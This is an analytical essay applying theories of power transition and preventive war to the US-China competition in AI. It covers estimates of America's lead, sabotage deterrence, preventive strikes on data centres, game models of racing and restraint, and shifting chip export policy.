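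Qian also doubts that talent is flowing back to China. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. This doesn't settle the matter, because the sample leaves out younger people who never emigrated. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says more and more of the top researchers educated in China are staying there.

Adoption is the hardest to compare. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the best models and China as betting on spreading AI through its economy and physical industries. Caixin Global (2026), citing the Stanford index, reports that China leads in industrial robots, but these robots don't necessarily use frontier AI. Beijing's targets for adoption are very ambitious, and Qian warns against mistaking Chinese plans for achievements.

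Revenue suggests the United States is still ahead. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But revenue understates how many people use Chinese models, because their makers give many of them away.

### The wider balance

Whether the United States is declining overall depends partly on how one converts yuan into dollars. The table uses IMF estimates of output and figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for military spending and warheads.

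| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| Output at market exchange rates, 2025 | about 63% (about 75% in 2021) |
| Output adjusted for price differences, 2025 | about 134% |
| Military spending, 2024 | about 31% |
| Nuclear warheads, 2025 | about 16% |
| Population | about 410% |

Organski's followers consider the range from 80 to 120 per cent dangerous. China is below that range on the first measure and above it on the second. Its fall on the first measure since 2021 comes largely from a weaker yuan and low Chinese inflation, while its real growth has remained faster than America's. If China grew by 4.5 per cent a year and the United States by 2 per cent, with exchange rates and relative prices unchanged, China would reach 80 per cent on the first measure in about ten years.

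The military figures understate China's strength near its own coast. China gets more for each dollar it spends than the United States does, concentrates its forces in Asia, and already has more naval ships. But the United States is still the stronger military power overall.

Copeland worries most about a state that leads in military power while its rival has greater economic and potential power. The United States partly fits that description, with stronger forces than China but a quarter of the population and a smaller industrial base. Its lead in AI is the main reason to doubt that its decline must continue, if it can turn that lead into economic output or military force.

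### What the two capitals expect

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and will continue to do so. Other Americans are less confident. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said the country was only six to nine months ahead, so every month counted. According to AEI, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a technology policy group, said at a hearing that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the twenty-first century.

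Anthropic says that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop distillation and the evasion of export controls. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures, but its range is not implausible, since the table above gives a lead of 13 months if copying ends and computing power does not change.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is that more is always better. A government that thinks this way can feel it is falling behind even when its lead is stable.

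Chinese policymakers seem less interested in who reaches superintelligence first. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that they aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, not to build artificial general intelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, writes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were racing to get there. This evidence comes mostly from outside analysts, though, and a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it.

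People in China's AI industry don't expect to overtake the United States soon. One of them says in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that Chinese researchers are very good at getting the most out of a few chips but lack the "risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". China's leaders are more confident about the overall balance of power. Xi Jinping told senior officials in 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side.

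### If the lead shrinks

If Chinese companies get more chips, copying continues, and the lag falls from seven months to two, the United States is the declining state that the theories describe, in AI as well as in its share of output.

The decline would be shallow if it ended there. A follower that relies on drafting can get close, but to go ahead it needs more computing power or a better method. A better method is possible, since Delaney notes that Chinese companies, being short of chips, may work on designs that need less computing power. Until such a design appears, the loss of a few months looks like one of Copeland's power oscillations, and American export controls are the kind of response he expects.

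The loss would matter more to American leaders who are counting on AI to preserve their country's wider position. If they believe that only AI can keep China from overtaking the United States in output, a shrinking AI lead makes the wider decline look inevitable, which is one of Copeland's two conditions for a major war.

### If the lead holds

If the lag stays at about seven months, neither state is declining in AI, and which one has reason to worry depends on the wider trend in their relative power. AI would change that trend little if it raised growth equally in both countries.

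But the two governments may read the same facts differently. Officials in Washington who measure the lead in months see that it is not growing, while China keeps building power stations and robots. Officials in Beijing who look at what the newest American models can do may see the lead growing. Both could conclude that they are losing, as Levy thinks France and Prussia may have done before 1870. Since a lead in AI is hard to observe, neither government could easily correct the other's mistake.

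### If the lead widens

In the third case, the United States cuts off China's access to chips and stops it from copying American models, those models speed up American research, and China's lag grows to 18 months or more. China is then the declining state in AI and the one with a motive for preventive action, even though it may still be rising in output.

A widening AI lead weakens a rising state's usual reason for waiting, but how much depends on AI's effect on growth. On the growth rates used above, AI would have to raise American growth by 2.5 percentage points more than it raises Chinese growth before China stopped catching up in output, which would be an enormous change. A military advantage from AI could worry Beijing much sooner.

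Levy thinks four expectations make the preventive motive strong. A widening American lead directly worsens two of them for China, which would expect to lose ground faster and end up further behind. A third, the probability of war, depends on what Beijing thinks Washington would do with its advantage. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. That is one analyst's guess about a system that doesn't yet exist.

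American policy can also make China fear decline. Chinese AI companies depend on American chips and models, and export controls and the crackdown on copying give them reason to expect less access to both. In Copeland's account of trade, a rising state that expects to be cut off starts to behave like a declining one. Trying to make the American lead as large as possible can therefore push China toward that behavior, an effect that the lag in months doesn't measure.

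Chinese doubts about superintelligence weaken the motive for now. Leaders who think language models will soon reach their limits won't expect an American breakthrough, and Rendall and colleagues think politicians generally are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But if Beijing changed its mind, it would realize all at once that it had been declining for years, and it would have little time to adjust.

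The United States would then be the rising state in Fearon's bargaining model rather than the declining one. The rising state has to make concessions early, and its promises are hard to believe. Delaney suggests that the US government could require American AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that any earlier promise would bind the government once it had an overwhelming advantage.

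## Could a shift in AI capability lead a state to strike?

If the American lead in AI widens, China's leaders gain a motive to attack before the gap becomes permanent. American leaders gain a motive to attack if the lead shrinks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms as AGI approaches, but they think a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's monopoly.

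### Four variables

In their framework, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, the pressure to attack depends on four things:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well the available preventive strategies would work;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable a clash with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive pressure without one.

This is close to Levy's list of expectations, but it also covers a government that does not expect war and fears only what a stronger rival would demand in peacetime.

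Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. There are good reasons to doubt these expectations, including the countermeasures Fearon describes and the slow spread of new technology through armies and factories. Some analysts also think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. That belief would calm a government that is behind, because it could expect to catch up, but alarm one that is ahead.

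How well an attack works depends on how long it delays the rival. If China is seven months behind and sabotage sets American laboratories back by three, China is still four months behind and has made the United States more determined. The harm to the attacker depends mainly on retaliation, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Whether a clash seems inevitable depends on what each government thinks the other would do with AGI, which neither can observe.

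### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Copeland's theory would also predict more danger from the state that already has AGI than from the state without it. The state with AGI would have marked military superiority and would know that its rivals were catching up. The state without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent because of a forecast about a technology it had never used.

The United States is a partial counterexample, because it didn't attack during its nuclear monopoly. But its arsenal was small, and a state with AGI might have better means, or believe it had them.

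CNAS (2026) divides the AGI race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. States would be most tempted to prevent a monopoly in the second phase and to preserve one in the third. CNAS adds that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither a distinct event nor observable. A government might then attack to prevent a monopoly that its rival already has.

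The leading state might also want to prevent a rival's monopoly on AGI. In 2026 an American analyst argued that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI first, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres involved.

### What leaders believe

All four variables are leaders' own estimates, so the risk of a strike depends on what they believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Import AI points out that this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, but saying nothing would leave officials unprepared. I think the case for explaining is stronger, since a government that discovers the danger late has less time to find an alternative to force.

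Exercises with human players give some evidence that beliefs matter in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an apparent AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, and that depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who thought the first mover would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, but Levy would expect haste and bypassed procedures to remove the alternatives to force.

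RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about an AI race in which either country might use military force, cyberattacks or other means outside normal peacetime statecraft against the other's AI industry, to secure a lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The designers want to learn when competitors resort to such actions, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so the game can't yet be used to estimate how often rivals would attack.

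Uncertainty can make a state more or less likely to strike. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-titled repost of a RAND paper, makes this point about preventive action in general. A government that can't tell how close its rival is may act early to be safe, or may decide that it doesn't know enough to start a war.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

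Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference with model training to physical damage to data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The proposal also includes limits on the spread of advanced chips and efforts to stay competitive, but it relies mainly on deterrence.

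Their reasoning about motives is close to Copeland's. In their view, a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence faces disaster whether the rival keeps control of it or loses control, so the state will act before either can happen. Root (2026) gives this some support in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He models the race between the United States and China as a series of games and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, though the possibility of preemptive strikes makes it less stable.

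The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because sabotage threatens a state with a much smaller loss than a nuclear attack does. Suppose A would gain 10 from a successful sprint to superintelligence and lose 3 in wasted effort if it were sabotaged. Sprinting is worthwhile unless A thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 77 per cent. If A would instead lose 1,000 in a nuclear attack, a 1 per cent chance of attack would be enough to stop it. A nuclear threat can therefore deter even when it is barely believable, whereas a threat to damage computers deters only if the sabotage is very likely to succeed.

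### Can the threat work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that it can. Michael Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold tells a government when to act.
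- A state that reaches superintelligence before the attack comes could block it, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas under MAIM it would depend on each side being constantly ready to strike first.

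Rendall and colleagues cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, alongside Burdette and Demelash for the view that a nuclear power is unlikely to go to war over a nuclear rival's AI research.

Hendrycks and a co-author, Adam Khoja, have published a response to their critics. The proposal also suggests an answer to the objection about targets, since a saboteur who can spoil a training run from inside doesn't need to destroy hundreds of sites. The objection about intelligence is weaker for China than for the United States. Delaney thinks American AI projects probably won't be secure enough to stop China from tracking their technical progress.

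The missing threshold is harder to deal with. A government could respond to vague suspicions with mild sabotage, since a mistake would do little harm. But mild sabotage also does little harm to the racing state, so it hardly deters it. Severe sabotage might deter, but a government would have to be very sure of its information before ordering it. MAIM is therefore probably a better description of how rivals will harass one another than of a stable peace.

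Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment that gives either country total dominance. He thinks neither government currently behaves as if such a moment were near. But he concedes that leaders who came to believe in a sudden breakthrough might act rashly even if they were wrong.

### The argument for racing defeats itself

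The belief in a sudden breakthrough is also the main reason people give for racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that reasoning for the sake of argument. They say advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

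For the advantage to be decisive, military capability would have to jump. If it rose gradually, other states could keep up or interfere. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. But if Chinese leaders believe that an American project will do this, they have every reason to stop it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

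- China doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean, which contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- The United States keeps the project secret, which is unlikely given its size.
- China thinks it can win the race itself, in which case an American victory is far from assured.

Katzke and Futerman argue that American nuclear weapons might not deter China from attacking. They think Chinese leaders might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, and that having non-nuclear options could make those leaders more willing to try. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but in Levy's terms it would be preventive.

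Their argument shows that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage can't consistently think that racing for it is safe. It doesn't show that war is likely, because they only assume the decisive advantage for the sake of argument. An American government that wants only a general technological lead could escape the trap, provided China could tell that it wasn't seeking a decisive advantage.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to separate from the rest of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe would disagree, because they see civilian and military AI as often functionally identical. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, Beijing can't tell an ordinary effort to build better commercial models from a rush to gain dominance, and the American government can't prove which one it is pursuing.

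### Holding back together

On Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather race whatever the other does. Suppose a country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could raise its confidence above that level.

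RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model of how long such confidence would last. Each state first decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives. A government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying. Fear of a catastrophe discourages cheating that would also endanger the cheater, but it doesn't discourage cheating to get to AGI first.

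As AGI gets closer, there is less time left to punish a state that cheats. If cheating brings a one-off gain of 5, and the rival's response takes away 1 a month, a state that cheats two years before AGI ends up worse off, but one that cheats four months before ends up better off. Governments are therefore least restrained just before AGI, when their motive to attack is strongest.

### If one side is visibly exploding

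Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland's claim that states have gone to war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival for something apparently harmless, such as training a computer model. Sabotage or strikes might also fail to end the programme.

They make an exception if one side's AI is evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems in a rapidly accelerating cycle. The other side might then risk nuclear war rather than accept a decisive disadvantage, as they think the United States did over the missiles in Cuba.

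A confrontation over AI might stop short of an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose a blockade, as Copeland would expect of a leader who could still reverse his country's decline. A government that discovered a rival's intelligence explosion might similarly issue an ultimatum demanding that the rival stop and admit inspectors. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and could easily confirm their removal, while a lead in AI is much harder to see. One side might also enter the crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and both might then expect to win.

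### Four ways to strike

A preventive war makes sense for a declining state only if the shift it prevents is large compared with the losses from fighting. The same comparison applies to smaller attacks. If a nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, and leaders think domination by a rival's AI would be just as bad, an attack is worthwhile when the danger it removes is greater than its direct losses plus the risk of nuclear war. The figures below are invented to show how the options compare.

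| Attack | Share of the danger it removes | Direct cost | Chance of nuclear war | Worthwhile if leaders put the chance of domination above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage | 5% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 4% |
| Attack on data centres | 20% | 1 | 10% | 55% |
| War over Taiwan | 25% | 10 | 10% | 80% |
| General war | 90% | included in nuclear war | 100% | never |

If leaders thought domination only half as bad as nuclear war, the thresholds would double, and only cyber sabotage could ever be worthwhile.

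**Cyber sabotage** is the most likely kind of attack because it is cheap and a government can deny it. It might achieve little, and Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. For the same reasons that make it likely, both sides could be sabotaging each other long before either believed that AGI was near. That would make each more suspicious of the other, and so increase the perceived danger that would motivate larger attacks.

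Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, and Iran was fighting a war already under way, not trying to stop a rival from reaching AGI. Bombing a site in China or the United States would be far more dangerous. The threshold for striking depends heavily on whether leaders think they can keep the fighting limited. It falls from 55 to 15 per cent if they put the chance of nuclear war at 2 per cent instead of 10. Overconfidence about controlling escalation could therefore be as dangerous as exaggerated beliefs about AI.

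The target can also make the attack less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient. If resilience halved the share of the danger that an attack removed, the threshold for bombing data centres would rise from 55 to 110 per cent, so no belief about AI could justify the bombing.

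**A war over Taiwan** would have causes besides AI. China claims the island, and RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) reports growing concern in Washington that Beijing may annex it by force or coercion. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. If Chinese leaders valued control of the island at 10 for its own sake, their threshold in the table would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. A shift in AI capability could therefore be enough to start a war even if it was nobody's main reason for fighting.

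However, a war over Taiwan would be a poor way for China to overtake the United States in AI. It would cut off new chips for both countries, but American companies already have many more chips than Chinese companies and would keep them. China would gain ground only as fast as its own factories could make up the difference.

**General war** does not meet Powell's condition, whatever leaders believe about AI. If war would destroy half the prize, a patient declining state would fight under that condition only if its chance of victory were about to drop by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably destroy much more than half.

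Leaders could still blunder into war. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They add that a weaker state losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Such a war would be preemptive, and credible reassurance during the crisis might prevent it.

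## What would each theory have the United States do with its AI lead?

Organski, Gilpin and Copeland wrote about economies, armies and trade, so most advice on AI drawn from their work is inference. The inference is firmest for Copeland, who gives explicit conditions for taking risks. Gilpin gives a way of comparing costs and leaves the choice to the government.

### A satisfied China or a wide margin

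Organski's followers argue that a great war requires both parity and a dissatisfied challenger, so the United States could keep the peace by removing either condition.

An AI lead may not prolong America's wide margin of power by much. On the growth rates used earlier, China's economy reaches 80 per cent of America's at market exchange rates in about ten years. If AI added a percentage point to American growth every year and nothing to China's, this would take about sixteen and a half years. After adjusting for price differences, China's economy is already a third larger, so on that measure the United States has no margin to protect.

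The alternative is to make China more satisfied by giving it a larger say in the rules for AI and some of the benefits while the United States is still ahead. The theory directly implies that the United States should start early, but not which concessions it should make, because researchers have no agreed measure of satisfaction and Beijing may care far more about Taiwan than about AI rules.

The two approaches also conflict. Refusing to sell chips to China widens the American lead but gives China a grievance. That may be acceptable if the United States can stay far ahead permanently. If it can only delay parity, it will eventually face a more resentful equal.

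### Cheaper primacy

Gilpin's preferred remedy for decline was to raise more resources by becoming more efficient. For AI, this means getting American hospitals, factories and government offices to use the technology, even over the objections of people who benefit from the old arrangements. This advice follows closely from his book.

Gilpin also thought governments could slow the spread of a technique but not stop it. An American government that agreed would treat export controls as a way to gain time, and weigh each month gained against what it had to give up. If doubling the American advantage in computing power adds as many months to the lead as halving the benefit of copying, as the earlier estimates imply, his reasoning favours whichever requires giving up less, or neither if a few months aren't worth it.

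The same reasoning favours concessions that give up little of the lead, such as exchanging reports of AI accidents. Selling China older chips is harder to judge, because it gives up little if Chinese companies will soon make chips as good, but a lot if they won't. Gilpin's warning about the Goths is a reason to refuse, but his theory doesn't settle the question.

### Soft-line policies and steady trade

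While the United States leads in AI, its decline doesn't clearly meet either of Copeland's conditions for an attack, so his theory points towards accommodation or containment. A president who saw AI as the country's last chance to stay ahead of China could still use the theory to justify a much harder line.

On Copeland's later account of trade, a ban on chip sales that looks permanent would remove China's incentive to behave moderately. The United States could instead limit sales and tell China what it would have to do to keep or regain access. The United States would still have reason to withhold its best chips, because trade also makes the buyer stronger.

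### A game about speed

The American government also has to decide how fast its AI companies should go. The theories of decline barely address this decision, but the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models it as a game between two countries.

Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. If they choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of developing AGI first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

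A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. The table uses invented numbers, with x = 0.3, A = 10 and B = 2 except in the last row.

| | Both cautious | Accelerating alone | Cautious while the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Shared cost of 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Shared cost of 1, and the winner gives the loser 2 | 6 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5 |

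When the shared cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 6. When the cost is 3, the game becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and a country should stay cautious if it thinks its rival is more than 53 per cent likely to do the same.

The model assumes that the countries are equals, but the United States and China aren't. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning whether both accelerate or both stay cautious. Accelerating alone would raise its chance to 90 per cent, while China could raise its own from 20 to 40 per cent by accelerating alone. Suppose also that accelerating harms both countries enough to outweigh a 10-point gain but not a 20-point one. The United States would then stay cautious if China did, but China would accelerate anyway, and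 the United States would have to follow. In this example, the leader is more willing to hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until then. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Suppose the shared cost is 1, and in each round without AGI, joint caution earns 0.1 more than joint acceleration, while accelerating alone earns 0.3 more. The threat keeps both countries cautious as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 59 per cent. Without the threat, joint caution would fail however distant AGI was.

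The threat works only if each country can quickly see what the other is doing. The model also assumes that both agree about the risks and rewards. They may not agree, because China's greater interest in spreading AI would make A − B smaller for China and give it less reason to hurry.

### Would any of them pool AI development with China?

The last row of the table supports sharing, though Abraham and colleagues don't discuss it in this form. If the winner gives the loser 2 of its 10, a country no longer benefits from accelerating alone. If the countries agreed to split everything equally, neither would gain by winning. Abraham and colleagues mention other writers who have proposed an international consortium whose members would have real-time access to the most advanced models.

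None of the three main theorists discussed developing a decisive technology jointly with the main rival, so the last column below is inference.

| Theorist | Closest thing he discussed | Probable view of pooling AI with China |
|---|---|---|
| Organski | A satisfied challenger supporting the order | Acceptable if it makes China satisfied, but no reason to speed up China's rise |
| Gilpin | Rome teaching the Goths to fight | Opposed, unless China would soon have the technology anyway |
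| Copeland | Trade that strengthens a rival but encourages good behaviour | Possible while both countries expect to keep needing the project |

What the United States shares matters as much as whether it shares. Giving China its best AI model would sacrifice about seven months of lead, and China could keep the model if cooperation ended. Sharing computing power would give up a much larger and more durable advantage, but the United States could cut off access if China used the chips remotely. The bargaining models support projects whose benefits disappear when either side leaves, so a jointly run data centre would be safer for the United States than handing over AI models or chips. The project could still leave China better at building its own AI models.

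The game also ignores concern about relative position, which would make an equal split worth less to the American government than the table suggests.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

China would also have to believe that the United States would share if it won. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with the United States as the rising state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a more modest promise, that the United States would never use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, even if it could do so easily. The promise is meant to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely.

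They identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the government's intentions may change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

States usually try to make promises believable by accepting some cost, and Patell and Guest compare several kinds:

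- **Costs that the state pays whatever it does later**, such as money spent on a gesture of goodwill. These don't work here, because a government that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains even more from avoiding an attack, so it would pay them too.
- **Costs that fall on the state only if it breaks its word**, such as damage to its reputation. These work only if they are at least as large as the gains from domination, and a dominant state may not need a good reputation.
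- **Costs that the state recovers by keeping its word.** For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

Housing chips abroad is the most promising of these, but the power shift problem affects it too. Chips worth 5 per cent of national output today would be worth half a per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the host and its rival at the same time.

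Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make domination impossible. Developers might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination or always refuse to help with it. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and China would have to verify the known systems and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a restricted system might produce dangerous weapons through ordinary research or help build a successor without the restriction.

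Some weaker measures are available now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. That requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an automated attack might meet neither condition. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that such weapons will soon exist.

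These measures might be enough because China's leaders would probably be uncertain about several things at once. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get that advantage first, and a 30 per cent chance that it would then use the advantage against them. The chance of domination would be 9 per cent. If American restraint cut the last figure to 10 per cent, the chance of domination would fall to 3 per cent. In the invented figures for different kinds of attack, even cyber sabotage was worthwhile only if that chance was above 4 per cent. If Chinese leaders were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the same restraint would still leave the chance at 10 per cent.

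### Preparing to fall behind

The United States could also reduce what it stands to lose. Frelinger and Mueller call their version of this "AGI Rideout". The United States would both make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster and leave future leaders with choices no matter who reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

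In the example used to explain Copeland's theory, a state in deep and inevitable decline had a 70 per cent chance of surviving if it went to war and a 60 per cent chance if it chose accommodation. If better defences raised its chance of surviving a later attack from 20 to 50 per cent, its chance of surviving under accommodation would rise to 75 per cent, so it would no longer gain by attacking. This is the best argument for responding to decline with resilience, and it holds even if the decline can't be stopped.

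Mazarr combines resilience with three other policies. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would improve its intelligence about Chinese progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. He admits that such promises alone wouldn't remove the distrust. The approach also carries a military risk, because a country that is very hard to disrupt may look to its rival as if it is preparing to attack.

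### Selling chips and withholding them

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the title *Winning the Race*, and Abraham and colleagues note its emphasis on national leadership. American policy on chips has been less consistent. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (2026) describes most of the changes:

| Date | Change | China's access to American chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad limits on advanced chips | Falls |
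| 2023 | The government closes gaps in the rules | Falls |
| January to May 2025 | President Biden requires licences worldwide, and the Trump administration drops the rule before it takes effect | Chinese companies keep renting chips abroad |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best | Rises, on paper |
| November 2026 | New licence rules for five countries and for foreign data centres serving Chinese companies | Falls |

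In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, replaced its presumption against H200 sales with a case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), exporters had to certify that there was enough supply for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States and guard against misuse through remote access.

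The sales were much smaller than the announcement suggested. By late February, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the government had approved 879,868 H200s and similar chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell. But Nvidia said in November that it had made limited shipments and had since stopped, despite having licences.

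The November rule dealt with another route. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* lists the five countries as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also covers sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the government had curtailed remote access and that older chips needed no further restrictions.

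Many members of Congress disagree. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill, opposed by the White House, to tighten controls on chip exports (Roll Call, 2026). At the end of November, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to verify the location of advanced chips and report diversions.

Copeland's theory suggests that China's leaders will pay more attention to this pattern than to any single rule. In four years they have seen the American government ban chips, allow them and close off other routes, so they have little reason to count on future supplies. The conditions for H200 licences concern testing and security, not China's behaviour, so Beijing can't secure its supply by, for example, showing restraint towards Taiwan. The United States is therefore strengthening a rival slightly without getting the good behaviour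 that would justify it.

### Refusing to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump rejected the idea, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that wouldn't happen. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to his view of AI as a contest with China.

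In RAND's game, this is a disagreement about the numbers. Someone who thinks the winner takes everything and the risks are exaggerated has a large A − B and a small c, and should accelerate. The company leaders evidently think c is larger, but they profit from AI and might gain from a slowdown that held back their competitors, so their estimate isn't impartial. Even if they are right, the United States does badly by slowing down alone, so the case for restraint depends on China agreeing to it and on each country being able to check that the other is complying.

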